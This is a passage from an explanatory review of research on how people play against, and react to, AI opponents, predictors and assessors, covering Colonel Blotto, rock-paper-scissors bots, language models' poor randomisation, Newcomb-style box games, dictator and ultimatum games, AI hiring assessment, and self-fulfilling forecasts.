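Dagaev and colleagues used a version of the game Colonel Blotto in which each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. A player wins a state by visiting it more often than the opponent does. Whoever wins more states wins the match.

An even split gives each of the nine states about 11 trips. A player can beat it by neglecting one state and making 12 trips to each of the others. An opponent who expects this can neglect two states and visit the remaining seven more often, and so on. The researchers therefore estimated a player's level of reasoning by counting the states that received more than 11 trips.

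In late 2025, 222 people submitted strategies for three tournaments. The first included only strategies from people, the second added strategies from several popular language models, and the third had 207 from each. The most common human plan, with five strong states, made up 54.6%, 50.2% and 48.3% of human entries in the three tournaments. The researchers conclude that people based their choices on the rules of the game and treated language models much like human competitors.

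But people had little reason to change their plans between tournaments. Plans with five strong states earned 34 to 44 more points than nearly even splits in all three tournaments, and people made up at least half of the opponents in each. Participants also entered all three strategies on one form, without seeing results in between, and the only prizes were signed books or a lunch with the researchers. The percentages are totals for the whole group, so individual changes in opposite directions, like those among Barak and Costa-Gomes's students, could have cancelled out.

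Some players missed an opportunity. There is weak evidence that plans with four or fewer strong states had an advantage over nearly even splits in the first tournament. They had none in the third, yet their share of human entries rose from 21.5% to 26.5%.

People won even though they treated the models as ordinary competitors. They took all of the top ten places in every tournament, against models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also used less varied strategies than people did, and in the third tournament 85% of the models' numbers ended in 0, 1 or 2. Newer models may play better.

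### Why the results differ

How an AI opponent is described may matter more than the fact that it is an AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes told students that they faced "advanced" chatbots, while the tournament form mentioned only "popular modern" language models.

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, tested how descriptions of an opponent affect bidding with 1,395 people. Pairs of players bid for a prize of 100 points over 30 rounds. Both players paid their own final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize. Some participants faced another person, and others faced one of two neural networks that had learned from human bids. The researchers varied what they told participants about the opponent without lying to them, so they could separate the effect of the description from the effect of the opponent's play.

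| What participants heard about a possible opponent | Change in the typical price, in points |
|---|---|
| A human | +6.7 |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 |
| An AI, with no further detail | −3.2 |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 |

Only the effects for "a human" and "trained to play optimally" were statistically significant. The estimate for the plain AI label, −3.2, is imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible. The researchers assigned descriptions by session, so other differences between sessions could have contributed to the results.

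The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their own bids when they were already ahead. Ferraz and Houf suggest that such raises may seem futile against an optimal machine, though they cannot determine the reason from their data. Lower bids are also not direct evidence of deeper reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that two descriptions of an AI can lead people to bid differently against similar play.

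The description mattered even when people did not believe it. Of those told that their opponent was certainly human, 61% guessed after the last round that they had faced an AI. They may have believed the opponent was human while they were bidding, since the researchers asked only at the end.

In other repeated games, playing with a machine, or being told so, has made less difference. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi found that people showed much the same range of strategic sophistication against learning algorithms as against each other, with only a trend toward more sophistication against the algorithms. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which three people and a bot contributed to a shared fund. The group's behavior predicted cooperation, but the label "human" or "AI" did not. In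 such games, people can learn from what the others do, so they may rely less on their prior expectations. Such learning cannot explain why the guessing game and the Blotto tournament differ, because players received no feedback in either.

Differences between the games could also explain the results. In the guessing game, a student who believes that an AI reasons perfectly knows what it will choose, because the equilibrium is a single number. Colonel Blotto has no equilibrium in which players choose one fixed plan, so someone who thinks the AI is cleverer still doesn't know where it will send its troops. Halevy and colleagues studied participants in a similar position, who trusted their opponent to be rational but could not predict the next move. Keeping a familiar plan is then reasonable. If so, believing that the AI is intelligent makes forecasts of people's play less accurate mainly in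 games where that belief implies a particular move.

Nobody appears to have tested these explanations directly by repeating the guessing game with current models. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which people play against either GPT-5.2 or another person, but the game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the main question is whether they cooperate.

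## Can people stop a machine from exploiting their patterns?

In a repeated game, players can adjust to an algorithm's moves while the algorithm learns from theirs. Experiments with rock-paper-scissors show that people can break their simplest habits and even beat algorithms that exploit those habits, but they lose steadily to algorithms that track longer stretches of play.

### How a simple algorithm predicts the next move

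The algorithms in these experiments, usually called bots, keep a table of the opponent's past moves, sorted by what happened just before each one. In every round, the bot looks up the move that has most often followed the current situation and plays whatever beats that move.

Suppose a player's first 11 moves are rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, paper, rock, scissors, rock, paper, rock. A bot that tracks only the player's previous move has this table:

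| Previous move | Then rock | Then paper | Then scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Paper | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Scissors | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The player has just played rock. The player has followed rock with paper three times out of four, so the bot predicts paper and plays scissors. A simpler bot that only counted moves would count five rocks out of 11, predict another rock and play paper.

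Like the alternating player in matching pennies, someone who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order gives the cruder bot no pattern it can exploit, but the bot with the table soon wins every round.

Countering the likeliest move is not always the best reply. Brockbank and Vul (2020), in *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, give the general rule, which is to choose the reply j with the highest value of:

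Σ p(i | x) × v(i, j)

Here p(i | x) is the probability that the opponent plays move i after the recent history x, and v(i, j) is 1 if j beats i, 0 for a tie and −1 if j loses. If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, scissors 35% and paper 25%, then paper beats the most likely move but gains only 0.05 net wins per round (0.40 − 0.35), while rock gains 0.10 (0.35 − 0.25).

Tracking more past moves can reveal subtler habits, but it leaves less data for each sequence of moves. Over 300 rounds, a table based on the last move has about 100 observations per row, while one based on the last two moves has nine rows with about 33 observations each.

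### Habits in games between people

Brockbank and Vul had 58 pairs of students play 300 rounds against each other. The winner of each pair finished 19 wins ahead on average, compared with 11 if both had played at random, so some players were exploiting their opponents. Their wins did not come in streaks, which suggests that they exploited steady tendencies rather than short-lived patterns.

The students' play could have been exploited much more. The researchers calculated that an ideal opponent exploiting any one of eight kinds of pattern could have finished an average of roughly 40 to 90 wins ahead, depending on the pattern. These figures overestimate what an opponent could achieve during a game, because they are based on the complete record of each game, and even random play appears to have patterns in hindsight.

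### Eight bots that exploit habits

In a second experiment in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) built a bot for each of the eight patterns. 194 students each played 300 rounds against one of the bots. The researchers told them nothing about the opponent or its strategy.

Several of the bots tracked shifts instead of moves. A player shifts up by choosing the move that beats the previous one, such as paper after rock, shifts down by choosing the move that loses to it, and stays by repeating it.

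| What the bot tracked | Counts in its table | Who won more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The player's shifts from their own last move | 3 | Players (17 of 21 finished ahead) |
| The player's shifts from the bot's last move | 3 | Players (22 of 26 finished ahead) |
| Shifts after each of the player's own moves | 9 | About even |
| Shifts after each of the bot's moves | 9 | Players |
| Shifts after a win, a tie or a loss | 9 | About even |
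| Moves after each pair of last moves by both sides | 27 | Bot |
| Moves after the player's own last two moves | 27 | Bot (4 of 20 players avoided losing) |
| Shifts after each pair of last shift and last result | 27 | Bot (4 of 26 players avoided losing) |

The average margins ranged from about 50 wins in the players' favor to about 50 in the bots'. A margin of 50 over 300 rounds is a gain of 0.17 per round, close to the 0.20 that a forecaster earns in matching pennies against someone who plays heads 60% of the time. The bots used the simpler rule of countering the most likely move, so a better algorithm might have won by more.

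Random play would have produced a draw on average, so the players who beat the simplest bots must have exploited a pattern in the bots. Such a pattern is easy to find. Suppose a bot has counted 20 shifts up, 10 stays and 10 shifts down. After rock it predicts paper and plays scissors, so the player wins by playing rock again. This works for about ten rounds, until the stays catch up with the shifts up. The bot then starts to predict stays, and the player can win by shifting down.

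Margins calculated from earlier games between people were a good guide to which patterns would be most profitable, with a correlation of 0.96 with the bots' actual margins. But the calculated margins were much too high. All eight patterns had looked worth exploiting, yet three of the eight bots lost.

### Where the reasoning fails

*Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), by the same two researchers, compares how well people notice patterns in an opponent's moves with how well they change their own. The two abilities had similar limits. People used simple shifts from one move to the next to beat opponents and to disguise their own play, but coped badly with anything more complex.

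In the part of the study about noticing patterns, 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots that followed a fixed rule 90% of the time and never adapted. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, report these win rates, where chance is 33%:

| The bot's rule | People's win rate |
|---|---|
| Always the same shift from its own or the player's last move (four bots) | 57.9% to 66.5% |
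| A different shift after a win, a tie and a loss (two bots) | 39.7% and 41.3% |
| A shift that depends on both the last result and its own last shift (one bot) | 34.1% |

A player could fail because she never thinks of the right rule, can't check it against the evidence, or can't work out the right reply. To separate these causes, Cross and colleagues used a program built on GPT-4o as a stand-in for a human player. The program writes guesses about the opponent's strategy in plain English, scores each by how well it predicts the next moves, and acts on the best. It did well and badly against mostly the same bots as people did.

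When the researchers gave the program the opponent's true strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. Giving it a list of the seven possible strategies helped almost as much. Letting it keep more guesses at once made little difference, and it played worse when its guesses were more varied. The main difficulty was generating the right kind of rule at all.

When the researchers hinted that the program should watch whether the opponent's shifts depended on the last result, its win rates against the two bots with that rule rose to 67% and 72%. Nobody has shown that the hint works on people, and the program differed from them in at least one way, since unlike people it failed against a bot that copied the player's last move. If people respond to the hint as the program did, a short explanation could be enough to let opponents break the habit, and a forecaster's advantage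 would depend partly on keeping secret what kind of pattern it uses.

Disclosure may not help with the most complicated patterns. The program still struggled against the seventh bot even with a full description of the bot's strategy, which took 352 words and nine rules.

### Players who know a computer may exploit them

The students in the eight-bot experiment were not told that the bot was modeling them. In *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*, Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2016) warned their 130 participants that some of the computer's strategies were "designed to exploit you", but did not say which strategy each person faced.

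The game was a form of hide-and-seek in which players hid from a computer in one of two places. They earned 1 point for escaping in one place, 2 points for escaping in the other, and nothing if the computer found them. To be safe from exploitation, players should choose the 2-point place only a third of the time, which guarantees them an average of 0.67 points per round. Against the exploiting strategies, they chose it about 55% of the time. That frequency alone would be enough for the computer to hold them to an average of 0.45 points per round by always looking there.

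The actual strategies did less damage, partly because they played the equilibrium mix about half the time. One used the player's last four choices, and players earned 0.60 to 0.66 points per round against it, slightly less than they could have guaranteed. The other targeted win-stay, lose-shift, the common habit of repeating a choice that has just won and changing one that has just lost. Players earned 0.71 to 0.74 against it, slightly more than the guaranteed amount.

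The study mainly tested whether people play predictably because they run short of working memory. Players had to remember a six-digit number in half of the rounds and a single digit in the other half. The longer number had no clear effect on how far their choices were from the equilibrium or on how strongly each choice depended on the one before. After adjusting for the computer's strategy, Duffy and colleagues found that players with the longer number earned slightly more in the early rounds, perhaps because they stuck to a simple plan. Those with the shorter number improved more as they went on.

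These results do not fit well with the idea that people fail to escape complex patterns only because those patterns take more memory to track. Brockbank and Vul used memory to rank their bots, but they also suggested that people may have trouble combining several pieces of information. Trouble thinking of the right rule would explain the results of both studies, since spare memory does not help much with a pattern the player never considers.

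Being good at reasoning about other people helps only a little. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025) gave rock-paper-scissors players tests of empathy, reading emotions, spatial perspective and similar skills. Only one test was even moderately related to how well people played. It measured how well they could follow chains such as "A believes that B thinks that C knows".

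### Random play or new patterns?

A player who stops a bot from exploiting her patterns may still not be playing randomly. She may have switched to a habit that the bot does not track, and another forecaster could learn that habit.

In *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games* (Spiliopoulos, 2008), participants played 100 rounds against each of three algorithms that exploited different kinds of play. People randomized better against algorithms that detected longer patterns. They also largely gave up win-stay, lose-shift against the algorithm designed to exploit it.

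But their new behavior still had patterns. Players used very similar strategies against each algorithm, and simple rules of thumb predicted their later choices at least as well as more complex learning models. A forecaster that had seen how some people played against an algorithm could therefore have predicted much about how others would play.

Randomizing better may also not be enough. People in that experiment became more random as the algorithms became more sophisticated, while those in the eight-bot experiment lost to the bots that tracked the longest histories. Both can be true if people become more random but not random enough. People have most clearly escaped the habit of win-stay, lose-shift. They gave it up in the 2008 study, drew in 2021 with the bot that could exploit it, and did slightly better than equilibrium in hide-and-seek against the strategy that targeted it.

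People can learn to be more random through feedback or practice. Brockbank and Vul cite a 1986 experiment in which participants repeatedly saw statistics about the sequences they produced, such as how often they alternated, until those statistics could no longer distinguish their sequences from a computer's. A forecaster could still look for patterns that those statistics did not measure. Studies of tennis serves and penalty kicks also found that professionals can vary their choices almost randomly, after years of practice against opponents who exploit any habit.

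Playing against another person might make people less predictable. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, tested this with nine participants, who played rock-paper-scissors against each other and produced 216 sequences of 300 moves. The researchers scored each sequence by how many distinct phrases a standard compression method needs to describe it, since repetitive play needs fewer. When people had played a computer that chose at random, the highest score was 84. Only six of the 216 sequences from play between people scored higher, with a maximum of 86.

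That is weak evidence, because most of the sequences stayed below 84 and a larger set of games tends to contain a higher maximum anyway. The researchers also found that after one player countered the other's most frequent recent move, the other player's choices became slightly more varied. But across the whole data set, this link was about as strong when they shifted one player's record in time so that the two players' moves no longer matched up. It was clearly stronger in the real games only when the other player had been favoring some moves heavily. Even if being countered does cause people to vary their moves, they seldom put each other under much pressure to do so. They chose the counter to the opponent's most frequent recent move about 34% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

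People who face an exploiting algorithm seem to change their patterns more than they become random. That protects them from a bot that tracks only one kind of pattern, as every bot in these experiments did for the whole game. A bot that tracked several kinds and switched to whichever was working would probably be harder to escape, but none of the experiments tested one.

### Are language models harder to predict?

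Software can draw random numbers, so an AI player should be able to randomize its moves more easily than a person. But language models that choose moves without a random number generator are often more predictable than people, and the training that makes them useful assistants can make them even more predictable.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. A base model is trained only to continue text, and an aligned model is trained further to follow instructions and behave safely. Each version played 500 ten-round games against an adversary that could read the model's probability for each move and always countered the most likely one. The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds for the larger, 70-billion-parameter models.

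| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Aligned with example answers only (Tulu-SFT) | −21 | 6 |
| Aligned with preference training (Tulu-DPO) | −34 | −30 |
| Full Tulu recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's own aligned version | −50 | −38 |

The aligned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. They also favored certain answers, choosing 7 far too often when asked for a random number from 0 to 10. The adversary had much better information than a bot that counts past moves, so these results show how much there was to exploit but not how quickly an ordinary opponent would find it.

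Newer models still have this problem, even though they reason before they answer. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports, as Foster does, that models work out the correct mixed strategy but do not carry it out. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models could play more randomly when told that random play was the equilibrium, while weaker ones stayed predictable whatever the prompt. Against weak opponents, even the strong models stopped randomizing and exploited their opponents' patterns. That is a sensible way to win, but it leaves the models open to exploitation by an opponent that only looks weak.

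Foster also gave his six models a simpler task with no opponent. Each model chose between two options ten times in a row, with instructions to pick each with probability one half, and could see its earlier choices. Five of the six switched from their previous choice 80 to 99% of the time. In matching pennies, a forecaster that always guessed a switch would gain 0.60 to 0.98 per round against such a player.

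The models also balanced the two options too evenly. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48. A forecaster can use this pattern to predict the remaining choices with certainty once one option has appeared five times. People who try to imitate a coin also alternate too often and balance the totals too evenly.

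*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models against the rock-paper-scissors bots that people had faced in the 2024 study, with 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 beat the bots with fixed rules more often than people did, mainly because they found the rules sooner. Their advantage was clearest against two complex bots that people had beaten only slightly more often than chance. Against the most complex bot, neither people nor models did much better than chance. The fourth model, the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

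The models had much less success against the bots that adapted to them. To find out why, Wang and colleagues used an automated search for short programs that reproduce each player's choices. The programs that best matched the three stronger models tracked the opponent's moves in more detail than the program that best matched people. But none of these programs, for models or for people, accounted for the possibility that the opponent was predicting the player's moves. The researchers treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose.

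A language model can avoid leaving an exploitable pattern by using a random number generator, though several of Foster's models did not use theirs when they could win a larger prize. If a model does leave a pattern, all its copies may share it, whereas a bot playing a person has to learn most of that person's habits during the game. Foster points out that experience against one copy could help an opponent exploit others with similar prompts and settings, but he leaves open whether adaptive opponents would learn to do so in practice.

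## What do people do when told that an AI predicts or assesses them?

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows a bot is modeling her has a clear reason to become harder to predict. Job applicants and shoppers usually lack that reason, because the AI that predicts or assesses them is not competing against them. In experiments they change their behavior anyway. Some people move toward what they think the AI predicts, some move away from it, and some move toward what they think it rewards.

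### Giving up a sure dollar

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about a choice that someone else has already predicted. Each participant chooses between taking two boxes, A and B, and taking only Box B. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system has predicted that she will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. She does not know the prediction, but she knows that the contents of Box B can no longer change.

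| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes only Box B** | $3 | $0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever the AI has predicted, so a participant who treats the prediction as already fixed takes both. But she may instead treat her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she thinks the AI is right with probability p, taking only Box B pays 3p dollars on average and taking both pays 1 + 3(1 − p). Taking only Box B then looks better if p is above two thirds.

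No AI predicted anything in either study. In the first, the program put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group, so participants who left Box A gave up a dollar for nothing. Still, 41% of the AI group took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel supposedly decided what was in it. In the second study, 42 to 45% took only Box B when told of an AI, compared with 15% when told of a random generator. Across both studies, being told that an AI had made a prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't, so a rise from 15% to 45% multiplies them by about 4.6.

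Half of the AI group in the second study first chatted with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The chat covered a recent purchase and their attitude to luck, then gave a description of their personality, and ended with a claim that the model knew what they would do next. The chat made no significant difference, so mentioning an AI was enough to produce the effect.

Belief in the AI's accuracy does not fully explain these choices. On average, participants in the AI groups expected it to match their choice 62 or 63 times in 100. At 62.5%, even someone who treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should take both boxes, because they are worth $2.13 on average and Box B alone is worth $1.88. People who left the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took it did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they tied their final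 choice to the one they had expected to make.

Some participants took only Box B for another reason, which was to defy the AI. They expected it to predict that they would play safe, but if it had, Box B would have been empty and they would have earned nothing.

Mentioning an AI also made people harder to predict. In the second study, guessing "both boxes" for everyone would have been right 85% of the time with the random generator, but only 55 to 58% with the AI.

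Human predictors have a similar effect. In the third study, 303 people read three stories with the same structure as the box game. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire the reader, based on a prediction of whether the reader will also interview elsewhere. Across the stories, people gave up the safe benefit in 11% of cases when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI had made one, and 37% when a human expert had. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the predictor's perceived authority matters more than whether it is a machine.

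*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 238 people judged fictitious predictions about their own behavior. Those with paranormal beliefs or positive attitudes to AI found the AI's predictions more valid. In the box game, however, attitudes to AI had no clear link with giving up the dollar, and people who knew more about AI gave it up more often. Whether someone believes a prediction may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will act on it.

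### Arbitrary predictions that became more accurate

In their fourth study, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play five rounds and showed them the AI's prediction after each one. The program always predicted "only Box B" for about half of them and "both boxes" for the rest. Overall, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although the program never learned.

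The increase came from people for whom the program always predicted taking both boxes. By the last round, only 31% of them still left the dollar, so the prediction was right for about 69%. In the other group, about half the participants left the dollar throughout.

Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, though much of it could also be ordinary learning from payoffs. When the program always predicted "both boxes", Box B was always empty, so anyone who left the dollar and took only Box B earned nothing. Players could learn from this to take both boxes even if they had no faith in AI.

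In the other group, Box B always held $3. People could have earned $4 by taking both boxes, but those who left the dollar still received $3 each time, and players often repeat a choice that has just paid off. The researchers did not run a version with five rounds and no AI, so they cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the money.

In the last round, 31% of participants still left the dollar, even though Box B had been empty every time. That was about twice the share in the second study's random groups. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy also stayed near 58% throughout. An observer who saw only the program's rising success rate might conclude that it was learning to predict people.

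### When people can read the forecast

Participants in the box game had to guess what the AI had predicted. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) showed people the prediction before they chose. Their 754 participants played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum, here 200 points worth £2, to give to a stranger who has no say.

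The researchers trained a simple statistical model on about 15,700 earlier decisions. It used a participant's age, gender, education, income and similar facts to predict whether she would send 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200. It picked the right range about 62% of the time. One group read a prediction such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points", while a control group learned that the model existed but saw no prediction.

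People who saw a prediction gave an average of 31.5% of the money, compared with 35.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. But their gifts were not significantly further outside the predicted range than the control group's. Gorny and colleagues measured the distance from each gift to the nearest edge of that person's predicted range, counting gifts inside the range as zero. The average was 4.3 percentage points below the range for people who saw a prediction and 2.9 points below for the control group (p = 0.196).

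Gorny and colleagues had expected people to depart from the forecast because of reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that seems threatened. In their theory, people enjoy believing that they have free will, and behaving as predicted weakens that belief. Among participants who scored above the median on a reactance questionnaire, seeing a prediction moved gifts 3.6 points further below the predicted range. It had no significant effect on the others. This comparison was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than their main test.

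Reactance is also hard to distinguish from self-interest here. A person who wants to prove a forecast wrong could give more or less than it predicts, but giving less leaves her with more money. Reactance does not explain why people gave less rather than more. An experiment in which defying the forecast cost money would be a better test.

Another group casts more doubt on reactance as the explanation. These participants learned that a "human expert", actually a participant in a preliminary survey, had tried the tool and decided whether to show them its prediction. Those who saw no prediction because the expert had rejected the tool gave only about 29%, significantly less than the control group, even though they had no prediction to defy. Gorny and colleagues suggest that these participants were responding to unkind treatment.

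Showing people a prediction reduces the accuracy of precise forecasts more than that of broad ones. A forecast of the average gift based on the control group would have been more than 4 percentage points too high for people who saw a prediction. A forecast of the range lost little accuracy, because much of the change happened within the range. Among people whose gift fell in the predicted range, the average was 46.8% for those who saw no prediction and 41.4% for those who saw one.

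The model's predictions also contained little information about each person. Gorny and colleagues report that roughly 70% of the data lay in the middle range, so predicting that range for everyone would apparently have been right more often than the model was. They told participants only that the model was 85.1% more accurate than a random guess.

More convincing forecasts might provoke more resistance. Gorny and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and others, who told people that a personality test could predict which of two card designs they would choose. Participants chose the opposite design more often when the researchers called the test moderately or highly accurate than when they called it inaccurate. As in the dictator game, defying the prediction cost participants nothing, because everyone received a flat payment.

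### Teaching an AI to be fair

People may also change their behavior because an AI is learning from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which a player can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing. Participants who were told that their answers would train an AI to make offers changed their play to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit themselves.

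An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two such experiments. Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from a person. In the training group, a webcam icon and a short text reminded participants that the AI was learning. The researchers did not explain how it would learn or what it would try to achieve.

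In the first experiment, with 213 people, the training group rejected more of the offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did (p = 0.01). The test statistic implies a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The two groups treated higher offers alike.

The second experiment added a group whose AI would make offers only to other people. This group and the people who expected to meet their own AI both rejected more low offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly. People rejected more low offers when an AI was learning from their answers, whether the offers came from an AI or a person.

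Participants lost little by rejecting an offer, because their bonus was only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to train an AI at their own expense if more money were at stake.

It is also unclear whether participants were trying to teach the AI anything. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* supports this view. In its three experiments, the AI learned how to respond to offers that participants or others would make later. Accepting low offers could therefore earn participants money immediately and again later, when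 they made low offers to an AI that had learned to accept them. People still rejected unfair offers, so careful planning for future rewards does not seem to explain their behavior.

A model trained on these answers would overestimate how often people reject low offers when no AI is learning from them. A player who used it to plan her offers would give away more than she needed to. Ending the training does not immediately restore people's usual behavior. In the 2024 paper, participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even though the researchers told them nobody would use those answers for training.

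### Presenting oneself as analytical

Job applicants have a clear reason to change how they appear, and they may have to guess what the assessor wants. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) compared people who expected an AI to assess them with people who expected a human assessor. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. The table shows four of the studies. The effect size d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and r runs from 0 to 1.

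| Setting | People | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for a real job | 278 | Self-rating from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 | d = 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | Analytical approach to a task, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 | d = 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | Reliance on thinking (1) or feeling (7) | 2.54 | 3.00 | d = 0.30 |
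| Application to join a research pool | 1,789 | Total rank of four analytical traits among eight | 16 | 18 | r = 0.11 |

The real job advertisement is the most realistic test but the least controlled, because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. In the research pool study, applicants ranked eight traits by how well each described them. A lower total for the analytical traits means that applicants presented themselves as more analytical, and 18 is neutral. The effect in that study was small, but the applicants had something real to gain.

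In another study, people who described themselves without any assessment rated their analytical approach at 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for those facing an AI. People adjusted their self-descriptions for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI.

The shift comes largely from people's belief that AI gives more weight to analytical traits than humans do. In the college study, participants rated the AI's emphasis on these traits at 5.79 out of 7 and the human's at 4.19. Goergen and colleagues then tried to change this belief. Applicants who first had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong presented themselves about as people did to a human. Those who had to explain why an algorithm might also focus on emotion and intuition presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human.

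A forecaster who corrects for the shift could therefore still be wrong if applicants hear something new about the AI. Suppose a company subtracts the usual increase from every applicant's analytical score. If a news story then convinces applicants that AI values intuition, the correction will make the scores less accurate.

AI assessment could change how applicants rank, because the effect was stronger among younger people and individuals may differ in how far they adjust. In the study with repeated assessments, Goergen and colleagues calculated that with a cutoff of 6 out of 7, 27% of participants would pass only if an AI assessed them. Some of them might have crossed the cutoff anyway, since people rarely give identical answers on different days.

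Telling applicants that an AI would screen them first but a human would make the final decision reduced the effect without removing it. The median rank total in that study was 18 with an AI alone, 19 with both and 20 with a human alone.

De Bellis says in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) that people become what they think AI wants to see, "analytical, rule-compliant, predictable". The studies support "analytical", but they did not test whether applicants became easier to predict, and a self-description written to please an assessor may reveal less about how someone will do the job. Rewriting a self-description also takes almost no effort, unlike changing a qualification or a work record that a model might score instead.

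### What people knew and what they could gain

| Experiment | What participants knew about the AI | What a change meant for them | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box game | It had predicted their choice, but they did not know how | Leaving Box A always cost $1 | More people left the dollar |
| Dictator game | The range it predicted and its stated accuracy | Giving less left them more money | Smaller gifts, mostly within the range |
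| Ultimatum game | It would learn from their answers, but they did not know how | Rejecting a low offer cost less than a cent on average | More rejections of low offers |
| Applications | It would assess them, but they did not know what it valued | A possible place or job, real in some studies and imagined in others | More analytical self-descriptions |

Only the dictator game let people defy a forecast they had read. In the box game, people who wanted to defy the AI first had to guess its prediction. Keeping a forecast private makes it harder to defy, but people may still change their behavior to suit the forecast or standard they imagine.

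Money explains only some of the changes. Applicants hoped to be selected, and dictators who gave less kept more. But leaving Box A could only reduce a participant's earnings, and people rejected low offers even when the AI they trained would only ever meet strangers. A model that assumes people respond only to payoffs would fail to predict these reactions.

Nobody in these experiments earned anything by being unpredictable. Most of the changes in average behavior had a clear direction, so a forecaster could regain much of its accuracy with new data, as with the students who played against chatbots. The box game is harder to forecast because mentioning an AI split people almost evenly between the two choices. Even with data on the new proportions, a forecaster would need more information about each person to predict who would leave the dollar.

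None of these experiments tested how people react to an AI that can predict them well as individuals. The box game used no real forecasts, and the dictator game used a rough model based on demographic facts. Naito and Shirado expect that an AI with proven accuracy could have a stronger and more lasting influence, but the 1975 experiment suggests that people may resist such a forecaster more.

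## Can a public forecast come true when people react to it?

When people in the dictator game saw a forecast of their gifts, they gave about 4 percentage points less than people who saw none. A forecaster that expected this could publish a lower figure. But people may react differently to the lower figure, so the forecaster would have to correct it again.

Morgenstern thought economic forecasters could not escape this problem. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which covered market prices, and the social scientist Herbert Simon replied the same year in a paper on election forecasts. They all argued that a forecaster can in principle find a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true even after it is published.

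### An election forecast

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support whoever is behind, so a forecast that she will win easily costs her votes. If the published forecast of her share is P, she receives:

result = 0.75 − 0.3P

| Published forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 3.0 points too high |
| 57% | 57.9% | 0.9 points too low |
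| 57.7% | 57.7% | None |

The 60% forecast is correct only if it stays private. A published forecast P is correct if the result equals P. This gives 1.3P = 0.75, so P is about 57.7%.

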